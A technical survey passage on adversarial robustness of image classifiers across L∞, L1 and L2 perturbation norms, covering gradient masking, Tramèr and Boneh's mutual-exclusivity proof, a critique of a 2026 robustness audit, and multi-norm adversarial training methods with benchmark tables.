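One reason PGD misses examples is that a high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.30 at one point in the ball and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The cross-entropy loss is 1.20, but the prediction is correct. At another point, the true class gets 0.45 and a single rival gets 0.55. The loss is lower, at 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy scores the first point higher, while one that compares logits scores the second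 higher. The conjecture could therefore be right about the loss even if PGD overstates robust accuracy.

The attack ensembles of Scionis and colleagues search for the smallest change that flips the label, and how they compare with AutoAttack depends heavily on the norm. Under L2, they matched or beat AutoAttack on nearly all defences with 4,000 queries (forward and backward passes), while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under L1, they did so on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. AutoAttack was hardest to match under L∞. So the conjecture has held up reasonably well as a rough guide to the L∞ ball, but PGD still overestimates robustness by a few points.

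PGD also needs changes to work well in other norms. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out that the steepest step under L1 changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. An attack that takes such steps needs a huge number of them, so they designed an attack that changes many coordinates in each step.

### How little the balls overlap

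A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. The table gives the size of four changes to such an image in three norms, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1.

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Within 8/255 under L∞? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | Yes, at a corner |
| Every coordinate by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 27.6 | Yes |
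| 100 coordinates by 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5 | No |
| One coordinate by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |

The L∞ ball extends much farther along its diagonals than along its axes. For an image with 3,072 coordinates and a radius of 8/255, the ball's corners are at an L2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 from its center and an L1 distance of 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96. Changing a single coordinate by 0.1 is enough to leave the ball, but a change of the same L2 length spread evenly over the whole image stays inside.

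The largest L2 or L1 ball that fits inside an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of about 0.031. Perfect robustness within that L∞ ball therefore does not guarantee robustness to most L2 attacks with a radius of 0.5, which is 16 times larger. Any protection beyond 0.031 depends on the shape of the decision boundary.

If the boundary is roughly flat near the image, the gradient of the score tells how much protection to expect. Let s be the image's score relative to the closest rival class and g the gradient of that score. The margins are then

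L∞: s / ‖g‖₁

L2: s / ‖g‖₂

L1: s / (largest |gᵢ|)

For the toy classifier with weights (3, 4), these formulas give the earlier margins of 1/7 in L∞, 1/5 in L2 and 1/4 in L1. The L2 margin is larger than the L∞ margin by a factor of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which is the square root of the participation ratio that Mehouachi and Jabari used. For an image with an L∞ margin of 8/255, the L2 margin can range from 0.031, if the gradient has only one nonzero coordinate, to 1.74, if all its coordinates have equal magnitude. The L1 margin can range from 0.031 to 96.

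L∞ training favors a small ‖g‖₁ for a given score, regardless of how the gradient is distributed across coordinates. A network can achieve this by relying heavily on a few coordinates, as the toy classifier did when its weights changed to (5, 0). That makes an attack concentrated on those coordinates easier.

### Handwritten digits and the learned threshold

Something similar happened on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Schott and colleagues compared the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, trained under L∞ at 0.3, with an ordinary network and with an ordinary network that rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying. The percentages below are accuracy under all attacks in the given norm, and the numbers in brackets are the median size of the smallest successful change.

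| Attack | Ordinary | Trained under L∞ | Rounded pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| L∞, up to 0.3 | 0% (0.08) | 88% (0.34) | 64% (0.34) |
| L2, up to 1.5 | 8% (1.1) | 35% (1.4) | 3% (0.9) |
| L0, up to 12 pixels | 19% (9) | 0% (4) | 38% (11) |

L∞ training made the network more vulnerable to attacks that change only a few pixels. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network. The training helped a little against L2 attacks, so Schott and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they say the L2 perturbations needed to fool the network are no larger than those for undefended networks.

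The L2 result depended almost entirely on the attack. Under the L2 version of PGD, the network looked very robust, with 88% accuracy and a median perturbation of 4.8. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, cut accuracy to 37% and the median to 1.4. Mądry and colleagues had tested L2 robustness with PGD alone and reported quite good accuracy even at a radius of 4.5. They had also expected attackers without access to gradients to be weaker than those with it, but here the Boundary Attack was stronger than PGD.

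The cause lies in the first layer. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the network, they found that it used only three of its 32 filters there, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter does no more than scale a pixel and cut off low values:

z = max(0, αx − β)

Tramèr and Boneh explain how this filter stops L∞ attacks while masking the gradient that other attacks rely on. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and an L∞ attack can raise them to 0.3 at most. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, z is still zero at that value. An L2 attack with a radius of 1.5 can raise six black pixels to 0.6 each, and all six get past the filter. But z is flat between 0 and 0.3, which makes the loss a step function along such a path. The gradient is zero at the start, so it doesn't lead PGD to raise these pixels.

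The network with rounded pixels supports this explanation. It had no adversarial training, yet its median L∞ perturbation was also 0.34, and it had almost no robustness under L2. Much of what looked like learned robustness on MNIST can be obtained by exploiting the fact that the images' pixels are nearly all black or white. Not every kind of threshold provides it, though. When Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, PGD fooled the network on every test image.

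The masking is only partial. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) found that the same digit network kept losing accuracy as a gradient-based L2 attack ran for more iterations. The paper attributes the slow decline to near-zero gradients in parts of the input space.

These results also cast doubt on the nearly doubled L2 margin that Mickisch and colleagues measured on handwritten digits, because they used DeepFool, which relies on gradients. On the network that Schott and colleagues tested, DeepFool gave a median L2 distance of 9.0, more than six times the distance that the Boundary Attack found. When DeepFool failed to find a small change, Mickisch and colleagues added noise to the image and retried until it succeeded, which may greatly overstate the margin. If their network learned similar thresholds, much of the apparent gain may be an artefact.

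Tramèr and Boneh trained their own digit networks and got similar results. At an L1 radius of 10, the L∞-trained network classified about 12% of images correctly, no better than an ordinary network. At an L2 radius of 2, it scored 11.3%, against 8.5% for the ordinary network. Training under L2 didn't carry over to L∞ either. The L2-trained network scored 0.4% at an L∞ radius of 0.3. This is not very surprising, because a corner of that L∞ ball has an L2 length of 8.4 on a digit image, far larger than any perturbation the network saw in training.

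The L∞-trained network had a lower loss under gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. It did better on their training objective by masking its gradients, without becoming robust in L1 or L2. The networks trained on L1 and L2 attacks seemed to become robust in their own norms, so adversarial training doesn't always lead to gradient masking.

### Colour photographs

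CIFAR-10 pixels take many intermediate values, so a simple threshold helps much less. Tramèr and Boneh trained one network on these images against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 and another against L1 perturbations of up to 2000/255, or about 7.8, which is enough to move seven coordinates across the full range of brightness. The L∞-trained network scored 71.0% under L∞ and about 19% under L1, while an ordinary network scored zero on both, so some robustness carried over but most of it was lost. Much more carried over in the other direction, with the L1-trained network scoring about 66% under L1 and 53.4% under L∞.

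The flat-boundary formulas don't predict this asymmetry. L1 training only pushes down the largest coordinate of the gradient, so ‖g‖₁ can still grow. Geometry limits how much robustness must carry over, and the rest depends on what the network learns from real images. For one simple kind of data, Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to L∞ and robustness to L1 can be mutually exclusive.

### Five kinds of change at many sizes

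The experiments so far use one radius per norm. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested a range of radii on larger images (224 × 224 pixels, from 100 ImageNet classes). They trained 50-layer networks on five kinds of perturbation, each at six or seven sizes, and then attacked every network with all 32 combinations of kind and size.

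Besides L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, they used two that no pixel norm describes well. JPEG compression converts an image into coefficients, and the JPEG attack changes each coefficient by at most ε. The elastic attack shifts pixels along a smooth field, by up to ε pixels, without changing their colours. During training, they chose a wrong class at random as the attack's target and set the attack's size at random between zero and the maximum.

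| Trained on | Attacked with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | L∞ | Slightly less accurate than L∞ training |
| L2 | L1, JPEG, elastic | More accurate than L∞ training |
| L∞, L2, L1 or JPEG | Weak elastic | Training helps |
| Elastic, ε of 4 or more | Elastic, ε of 4 or more | Training generally helps |
| Elastic, ε of 4 or more | L∞, L2, L1, JPEG | Training does harm |

The harm from elastic training appears only at large radii, so an experiment with one small radius would not have shown it. It is also the study's clearest example of training that improves robustness to one kind of change while reducing robustness to others.

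L2 training kept its advantage at every radius where L∞ training was useful. Against the stronger half of the attacks, a single L2 network, trained at the largest radius, roughly matched or beat the best L∞ network for each attack. Kang and colleagues present this as some evidence that L2 is the better norm to train on.

The attack sizes they compared may explain part of this result. They matched an L∞ radius of 1 (on the 0–255 scale) with an L2 radius of 300, a radius of 2 with 600, and so on. These images have 150,528 coordinates, so a random point in the L∞ ball of radius 1 has an L2 length of about 224, and a corner has a length of 388. The matching L2 ball contains nearly all of the L∞ ball except the regions near its corners, along with many concentrated changes outside the L∞ limit. It makes sense that L2 training lost only a little robustness under L∞ attacks, since the strongest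 of these tend to end near the corners.

Kang and colleagues also showed that a badly chosen range of attack sizes can mislead. They deliberately left out the small sizes of the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large sizes of the L∞ and L2 attacks. L1 then looked like a stronger attack than L∞, L2 and JPEG, and training on the other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic ones. Both effects disappeared when they used the full range. They advise starting at a size so small that training on it hardly lowers clean accuracy, and going up to one that either defeats adversarially trained networks or confuses people.

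All of these accuracies are upper limits on robustness. An attack that must make the network predict one randomly chosen class is usually weaker than one that can cause any mistake, and the team wasn't confident that it had fully solved the elastic attack's optimisation problem. The comparisons between kinds of training are probably more reliable than the absolute accuracies.

### The audit of April 2026

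Networks have improved a lot since 2019, but most published defences for CIFAR-10 still target one norm. In *AUTO-ART*, a paper about a software package for testing robustness, Talluri (2026) examined ten such defences from the L∞ ranking of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack. Average accuracy across five categories (L∞, L2, L1, spatial changes and semantic changes) was 12.3 points below the L∞ score. L1 was the worst category for every network, with accuracy an average of 23.5 points below the L∞ score. The ten L∞ scores average 63.6%, so the mean worst case would be about 40%.

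Talluri copied the L∞ scores from the leaderboard as it stood in March 2026. They range from 43.2%, for the random-start FGSM network of Wong and colleagues, to 71.1%. Talluri reports measuring the drops in other norms but gives no table of results for each network, so readers can't check the averages.

There are other reasons for caution. The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, but the detailed results give it as 11.2. The paper also gives 23.5 as the drop for one leading network. The reported spread across the ten networks is 1.8 points, surprisingly small given that their L∞ scores differ by as much as 28.

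Talluri also doesn't report the radius that produced the worst case. The settings list L1 radii from 1 to 10, L2 radii from 0.1 to 2, and L∞ radii up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255. An L∞ attack that large would probably leave these networks with almost no accuracy, so the 23.5-point drop can't be the worst over everything listed. The drop could be close to zero with a small L1 radius and far greater with a large one. In the 2019 experiment on CIFAR-10, switching from L∞ to L1 lowered accuracy by about 52 points. Talluri also lists only one L1 attack, and a stronger set might have found more adversarial examples.

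The direction of the result agrees with the older experiments, and the geometry gives reason to expect trouble in L1. The size of the drop is much less certain. Better figures would require accuracy curves over many radii, which Scionis and colleagues have begun to compute in the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. They note that existing benchmarks don't cover sparse perturbations, so a defence can rank first without being tested against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot.

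## A proof that two kinds of robustness can exclude each other

A network trained against L∞ attacks may fail against L1 attacks because of its training procedure, which could be improved, or because of the data. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that for one simple kind of data, no training procedure can make a classifier robust to both. On such data, any classifier's error rates under two small attacks, one in each norm, average at least one half.

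### One strong feature and many weak ones

They took their data model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which used it to study the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. Two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, and d weak features, x₁ to x_d:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

xᵢ = ηy + normal noise of variance 1, drawn separately for each weak feature

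The mean η equals α/√d for a constant α, so the weak features get weaker as their number grows. With α = 2 and d = 10,000, η is 0.02. Each weak feature then has the right sign only 50.8% of the time, but their sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. Setting p₀ to 97.7% as well makes the strong feature as informative as all the weak ones combined.

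An attacker can disguise one class as the other by flipping the strong feature or by shifting every weak feature by 2η = 0.04, and the norm determines which change is smaller.

| Change | L∞ size | L2 size | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the strong feature | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shift all 10,000 weak features by 0.04 | 0.04 | 4 | 400 |

The table gives the error rates of three simple classifiers when the attacker has an L∞ radius of 0.04 or an L1 radius of 2.

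| Classifier | No attack | L∞, 0.04 | L1, 2 | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 2.3% | 2.3% | 100% | 51.1% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The L∞ attack moves the sum by 0.04 × 10,000 = 400, from 200 to −200, while the L1 attack moves it only from 200 to 198. The strong feature is vulnerable to the L1 attack but resists the L∞ attack. The theorem shows that no classifier can get around this by using both kinds of feature and switching between them as needed.

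### Why no classifier can do better

The proof needs only two fixed attacks, and neither depends on the classifier. The L∞ attack subtracts 0.04y from each weak feature, changing its mean from 0.02y to −0.02y. The L1 attack replaces x₀ with −x₀.

1. Apply the L∞ attack to class +1. The strong feature still looks like class +1, but the weak features now look like class −1.
2. Apply the L1 attack to class −1. The weak features still look like class −1, but the strong feature now looks like class +1.
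3. Both attacks have produced the same distribution, because the strong and weak features are independent within each class. The classifier therefore answers +1 with the same probability, a, in both cases. It is right with probability a on the inputs from class +1 and 1 − a on those from class −1.
4. Swap the classes. The L∞ attack on class −1 and the L1 attack on class +1 also produce a common distribution. If the classifier answers +1 there with probability b, it is right with probability 1 − b under L∞ and b under L1.
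5. Each class supplies half the inputs, so the two accuracies are

L∞: ½(a + 1 − b)

L1: ½(1 − a + b)

The error rates under the two attacks add up to 1, so they average one half. Allowing other attacks within the same radii can only raise the error. An attacker who picks the worse of the two attacks for each input causes at least the average error, so union accuracy can't exceed one half either.

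The argument does not depend on using a neural network, on how the classifier is trained or on the amount of data. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, state the general principle that if attacks can make an example of one class indistinguishable from an example of another, any classifier gets at most one of them right. They use it to derive a formula for the lowest possible error with two classes and any perturbation set.

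Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. Their formal definition requires an average error of at least 1/C, where C is the number of classes. This equals the error of random guessing only when C = 2. With ten classes, the required error is 10%, while guessing has an error of 90%. The proof extends to other pairs of norms Lp and Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, such as L1.5 and L3, but not to L2, which would pair with itself.

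### Rotations and translations

A similar result holds for L∞ noise and small rotations or translations. In this case the features form a grid, like pixels, and the strong feature has mean y and variance 1/α² instead of taking only two values. The weak features are statistically interchangeable, so the effect of a rotation or translation depends only on where it moves the strong feature.

Suppose the attacker can move it to any of N positions. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N = 7 × 7 = 49. One unusual value among 49 noisy ones is hard to spot, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that the attacker can make an input nearly indistinguishable from one whose strong feature has the opposite sign. The rest of the argument runs as before, and the average error is at least

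½ − O(1/√N)

The last term is some constant times 1/√N. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so they also estimated the limit by simulation for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. Two separate classifiers can each have an error below 10%, one under L∞ perturbations and the other under rotations and translations, but no single classifier can have an average error below about 42.5% across the two.

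### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

So far the attacker has chosen one kind of change for each input. In a mixed attack, which Tramèr and Boneh call affine, the attacker uses a share β of the budget for one kind and 1 − β for the other.

An attacker gains nothing by mixing two norms against a linear classifier. A mixture changes the score by a weighted average of the two separate effects, so its effect can't exceed the larger one. On the toy classifier with weights (3, 4), an L∞ change of 0.1 lowers the score by up to 0.7, an L1 change of 0.2 lowers it by up to 0.8, and half of each lowers it by 0.75.

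Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, use the same geometry to get L2 robustness from L∞ and L1 robustness. On CIFAR-10, the union of the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 and the L1 ball of radius 12 contains an L2 ball of radius only about 0.22. But a linear classifier that is robust on both balls is also robust to all mixtures of perturbations from the two. By the paper's formula, these mixtures contain an L2 ball of radius 0.61, which is larger than the usual test radius of 0.5. For deep networks, Croce and Hein offer this only as a rule of thumb.

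Non-linear classifiers can be vulnerable to attacks that mix the two norms. For the same 10,000 weak features, an L∞ radius of 0.03 and an L1 radius of 3, Tramèr and Boneh construct a non-linear classifier whose error is at most 35% when the attacker has to choose one norm. An attacker who mixes them uses two thirds of the L∞ radius to shift each weak feature by 0.02 and one third of the L1 radius to move the strong feature to 0. The input then contains no information about its class, so every classifier has an error of 50%.

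Combining noise with rotations or translations makes a stronger attack than either alone, even against linear classifiers. Swapping the strong feature with a single neighbour may do as much damage as any larger move, but it uses only 2 of the N positions. With N = 49, that leaves 96% of the noise budget. In the proof's example, an input has a score of 1.1 units, and the swap and the full noise each reduce it by 1. Neither alone flips the label, but the swap and 96% of the noise together reduce the score by 1.96, which is enough to flip it.

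### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several attacks at once to see whether the same conflict occurs with real images. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each training image and trains on the result with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all the results and averages their losses. The compute needed for both grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

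For L1, both strategies used the team's own attack, SLIDE (sparse L1 descent), which changes many coordinates in each step:

1. Compute the gradient and select the coordinates where it is largest, for example the top 1%, or about 31 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.
2. Leave out any that are already at 0 or 1 and would have to move further out.
3. Move the others by equal amounts in the direction of their gradient signs, and return to the L1 ball if the step has left it.

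When the selected share stayed constant during training, the network overfitted to that one sparsity, so robustness to a narrow version of the attack didn't carry over even within one L1 ball. Drawing the share at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack solved this. However, SLIDE is no longer a strong test. Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that established L1 attacks were weaker than they should be because they didn't properly account for the limits on pixel values, and that earlier work had overestimated L1 robustness. The L1 accuracies below are therefore probably somewhat too high.

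The table gives union accuracy, measured in 2019 on 1,000 test images. The radii are 4/255 (L∞) and 2000/255 (L1) on CIFAR-10, and 0.3 (L∞), 10 (L1) and 2 (L2) on MNIST. "Spatial" means translations of up to 3 pixels with rotations of up to 30 degrees. The "no trade-off" column gives the lowest accuracy among networks that were each trained and tested on a single attack. A single network could reach this figure if robustness to one attack did not reduce accuracy under the others, and if its failures under the different attacks fell on the same images as much as possible.

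| Images and attacks | Best network trained on one attack | Avg | Max | No trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and spatial | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ and spatial | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| MNIST, L∞, L1 and L2 | 6.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 71.8% |

Training on several attacks helped in every row, sometimes by a lot. In the first three rows, the better strategy still had 5 to 8 points more error than it would without a trade-off.

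The failures were mostly on the same images. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) points out that union error is lowest when the images vulnerable to one attack include all those vulnerable to the other, and highest when the two groups don't overlap. The max network for L∞ and L1 on CIFAR-10 failed on 34.3% of images under L∞ and 37.5% under L1, so its union error could have been from 37.5% to 71.8%, and it was 38.9%. Some images seem harder to classify robustly than others, whichever norm the attacker uses.

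Part of the shortfall was clearly avoidable. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black areas at its edges, so a program could send images with these areas to a network trained on spatial attacks and all others to the L∞-trained one. By the paper's figures, this would average about 77% over the two attacks, compared with 73.0% for the avg network, which didn't learn this simple rule through adversarial training.

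Results for mixed attacks roughly matched the theory's predictions. Combining L∞ noise with rotations and translations cut the accuracy of the max networks from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Combining L∞ with L1 on CIFAR-10 cut it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh treat this as no real gain for the attacker, though the networks misclassified 31 more images out of 1,000.

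### The digit network that seemed robust

The trade-off only partly explains the large shortfall in the last row. The max network for three norms looked fairly robust under gradient-based attacks, with 71.7% accuracy under L∞ PGD, 72.1% under SLIDE and 75.7% under L2 PGD. But the gradient-free Boundary Attack lowered its L2 accuracy to 59.7%, and its union accuracy across all attacks was 52.4%.

The network had learned the same kind of threshold filters as the L∞-trained one, which hide the gradient from L1 and L2 attacks. Training included those attacks, but they couldn't find the damaging changes, so the loss stayed low even though the network wasn't robust. This contradicts the earlier belief that training on a strong attack such as PGD prevents gradient masking. It also makes the 19-point gap poor evidence for a conflict between norms, because the gap partly reflects the attacks' failure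 during training. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several norms, but expected both to take a lot of computation.

### How much of this applies to photographs

The theorem depends heavily on its radii. An L∞ attack keeps the strong feature within 0.04 of +1 or −1, and if the L1 radius were 1.95 instead of 2, an L1 attack could no longer move the feature from one of these ranges to the other. A classifier could then use the strong feature when it lies in either range and the sum of the weak features otherwise. Its error would be 2.3% under L∞ and about 4.6% under L1, an average below 4%. The jump to 50% at a radius of 2 occurs because the strong feature takes exactly two values, which is rare for features of photographs.

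Some parts of the model are more realistic. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* found that ordinary networks give weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarially trained ones rely on a few strongly correlated pixels. Attacks under the two norms also exploit different changes in practice. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019), none of the L1 adversarial examples found for ordinary networks lay inside the L∞ ball, and none of the L∞ examples lay inside the L1 ball.

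But on CIFAR-10, at the radii that researchers use, robustness to L∞ attacks does not exclude robustness to L1 attacks. The max network of 2019 had an average error of 36% under the two attacks, while guessing would give 90%. Croce and Hein later applied the max strategy to an L∞-trained network for only three epochs, with radii of 8/255 for L∞ and 12 for L1. Accuracy under L1 rose by 38 points, from 7.7% to 46.1%, and accuracy under L∞ fell by 3, from 48.1% to 45.2%, so the two kinds of robustness still conflict, but the gain is much larger than the loss.

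It is harder to say whether even the remaining loss is unavoidable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the L∞ distance between images of different classes and found a minimum of 0.212 on the CIFAR-10 training set, nearly seven times the usual radius. It concluded that robust classifiers exist for such data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the toy data would pass the same test. In any realistic sample of that data, any two inputs differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, a hundred times the L∞ radius. A classifier could memorise the sample and be robust on it, but the theorem would still apply to new inputs. People can usually recognise a photograph after either kind of attack, which is a better reason to expect that a robust classifier exists.

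Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it may take too many examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that if an L∞-robust classifier exists, one can be learned from a number of examples exponential in the input's dimension, and that for some data a much smaller number is not enough. For an image with 3,072 coordinates, that number is impractically large. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. Both the max and avg networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they satisfied both demands there and lost their robustness only on new images. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, likewise found that adversarially trained networks were far from the lowest error that the overlaps between attacked images allow, and that the gap was much larger with many classes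 than with two.

The proof also requires that nobody can tell an L∞-attacked input from an L1-attacked one. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two can be told apart on a different toy task. The paper's defence, which identifies the kind of attack and then uses a network trained for it, beat earlier ones by more than 5% on the union of L1, L2 and L∞ attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. So attacks on real images seem to leave recognisable traces, and the proof's requirement probably fails there.

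In the proof, each point of accuracy gained under one attack is a point lost under the other. Conflicts between real attacks are less regular. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network on one attack at a time and measured the effect on others, from a set of 21 that includes fog, blur and attacks limited by each of the three norms. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of those reduced robustness to norm-limited attacks. They attribute the conflicts to gradients that pull the weights in different directions and to weights that drift too far during fine-tuning. A better training procedure could reduce both, but union accuracy is still well below clean accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026)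 reports a union accuracy of 39.7% and a clean accuracy of 73.6% for the same network.

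## Training on several perturbation types at once

Researchers usually test robustness to several norms by attacking one CIFAR-10 network with L∞ changes of up to 8/255, L2 changes of up to 0.5 and L1 changes of up to 12. Union accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, so it can't exceed the lowest of the network's three single-norm accuracies. L∞-trained networks typically have a union accuracy below 10%, and the best multi-norm network so far reaches 53.3%.

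### One search through three balls

The "max" strategy of Tramèr and Boneh runs a separate attack in each norm and trains on the most damaging result, while "avg" trains on all of them. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks into one. Their method, multi steepest descent, repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
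2. Take one trial step per norm. The L∞ step moves every coordinate by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step moves the few coordinates with the largest gradients.
3. Project each of the three results back onto the ball of its own norm.
4. Compute the loss at all three points and continue from the one with the highest loss.

Suppose the toy classifier has weights (3, 4) at the starting point, and the step sizes are 0.05 in L∞, 0.08 in L2 and 0.09 in L1. The steps lower the score by 0.35, 0.40 and 0.36, so the attack keeps the L2 step. If the boundary is curved and the weights at the new point are (1, 6), the L1 step now lowers the score most, by another 0.54. The total change is then (−0.048, −0.154), with an L2 size of 0.16 and an L1 size of 0.20. With radii of 0.15 for L2 and 0.25 for L1, this point is inside the L1 ball but outside the L2 ball, so the attack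 may use it, although a search confined to the L2 ball could not reach it.

Multi steepest descent improves on max only because the separate attacks are imperfect. If each attack found the highest loss in its own ball, max would already find the worst perturbation in the union.

The table gives the 2020 results of Maini and colleagues for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with perturbation radii of 0.03 (L∞), 0.5 (L2) and 12 (L1). They ran many attacks on 1,000 images, restarting most of the attacks ten times.

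| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The network trained only on L1 attacks scored 7.9% under L1. It resisted the gradient-based L1 attack reasonably well, but gradient-free attacks broke it. The L1 attack used in training was therefore weak, which may also have hurt max.

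On handwritten digits, with radii of 0.3, 2 and 10, multi steepest descent reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, against 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg. It was also easier to tune, as about 40% of its trial runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the runs with max exceeded 40%. Gradient-free attacks again caused most of the losses, and the weaker networks had more of the threshold filters that mask gradients on digits. Tramèr and Boneh measured 52.4% for their max network at these radii, with a different set of attacks, so the true lead over max may be smaller than 16 points.

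### Two norms that cover the third

Croce and Hein proposed to leave out L2 attacks altogether. Their method, extreme-norm adversarial training, uses either an L1 or an L∞ attack on each batch. The justification is exact for a linear classifier. Let g be the gradient of its score. The square of the L2 norm is a sum of gᵢ · gᵢ, and replacing one factor in each term by the largest |gᵢ| can only increase the sum:

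‖g‖₂² ≤ (largest |gᵢ|) · ‖g‖₁

The margins are the score divided by ‖g‖₁ (L∞), ‖g‖₂ (L2) and the largest |gᵢ| (L1), so the inequality becomes

L2 margin ≥ √( L∞ margin × L1 margin )

For the toy classifier with weights (3, 4), this guarantees an L2 margin of √(1/7 × 1/4) ≈ 0.19, and the true margin is 0.2. With an L∞ margin of 8/255 and an L1 margin of 12, it gives 0.61, the L2 radius that Croce and Hein found for mixtures of L1 and L∞ changes. This exceeds the test's radius of 0.5. Similar bounds hold for the other norms between L1 and L∞.

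The mixtures form the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. A curved boundary can cut into the hull while staying outside both balls, but a flat one can't. An attacker could then change one coordinate by slightly more than 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 by about 0.004. This perturbation is just outside both balls, but its L2 size is only 0.22.

Deep networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein tested the flat-boundary argument by training networks with several pairs of L∞ and L1 radii, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The product of the two radii is the same for every pair, so the flat-boundary guarantee stays at about 0.61, while the guarantee from the balls alone ranges from 0.13 to 0.44. The trained networks had similar L2 robustness for all pairs, as the argument predicts. However, they all started from the same L∞-trained network, which already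 had 60% accuracy under L2 perturbations of radius 0.5, so some of the similarity may come from that starting point.

The method chooses the norm for each batch in proportion to recent errors:

probability of an L1 attack = L1 error / (L1 error + L∞ error)

The method picks L1 for 64% of the batches when the errors are 92% under L1 and 52% under L∞, which is roughly what an L∞-trained network has. It calculates these errors from attacks that training has already run, so this takes no extra computation.

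Croce and Hein also retrained the competing methods from scratch on an 18-layer network, this time with radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. They tested the resulting models with the two strongest gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
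| One norm at random per batch | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| Extreme-norm | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Multi steepest descent no longer has its 12-point lead over max. The reason is probably better attacks during training, since L1 training also works here, with 59.5% accuracy under L1. That would fit the argument that a merged search helps only when the separate searches fail.

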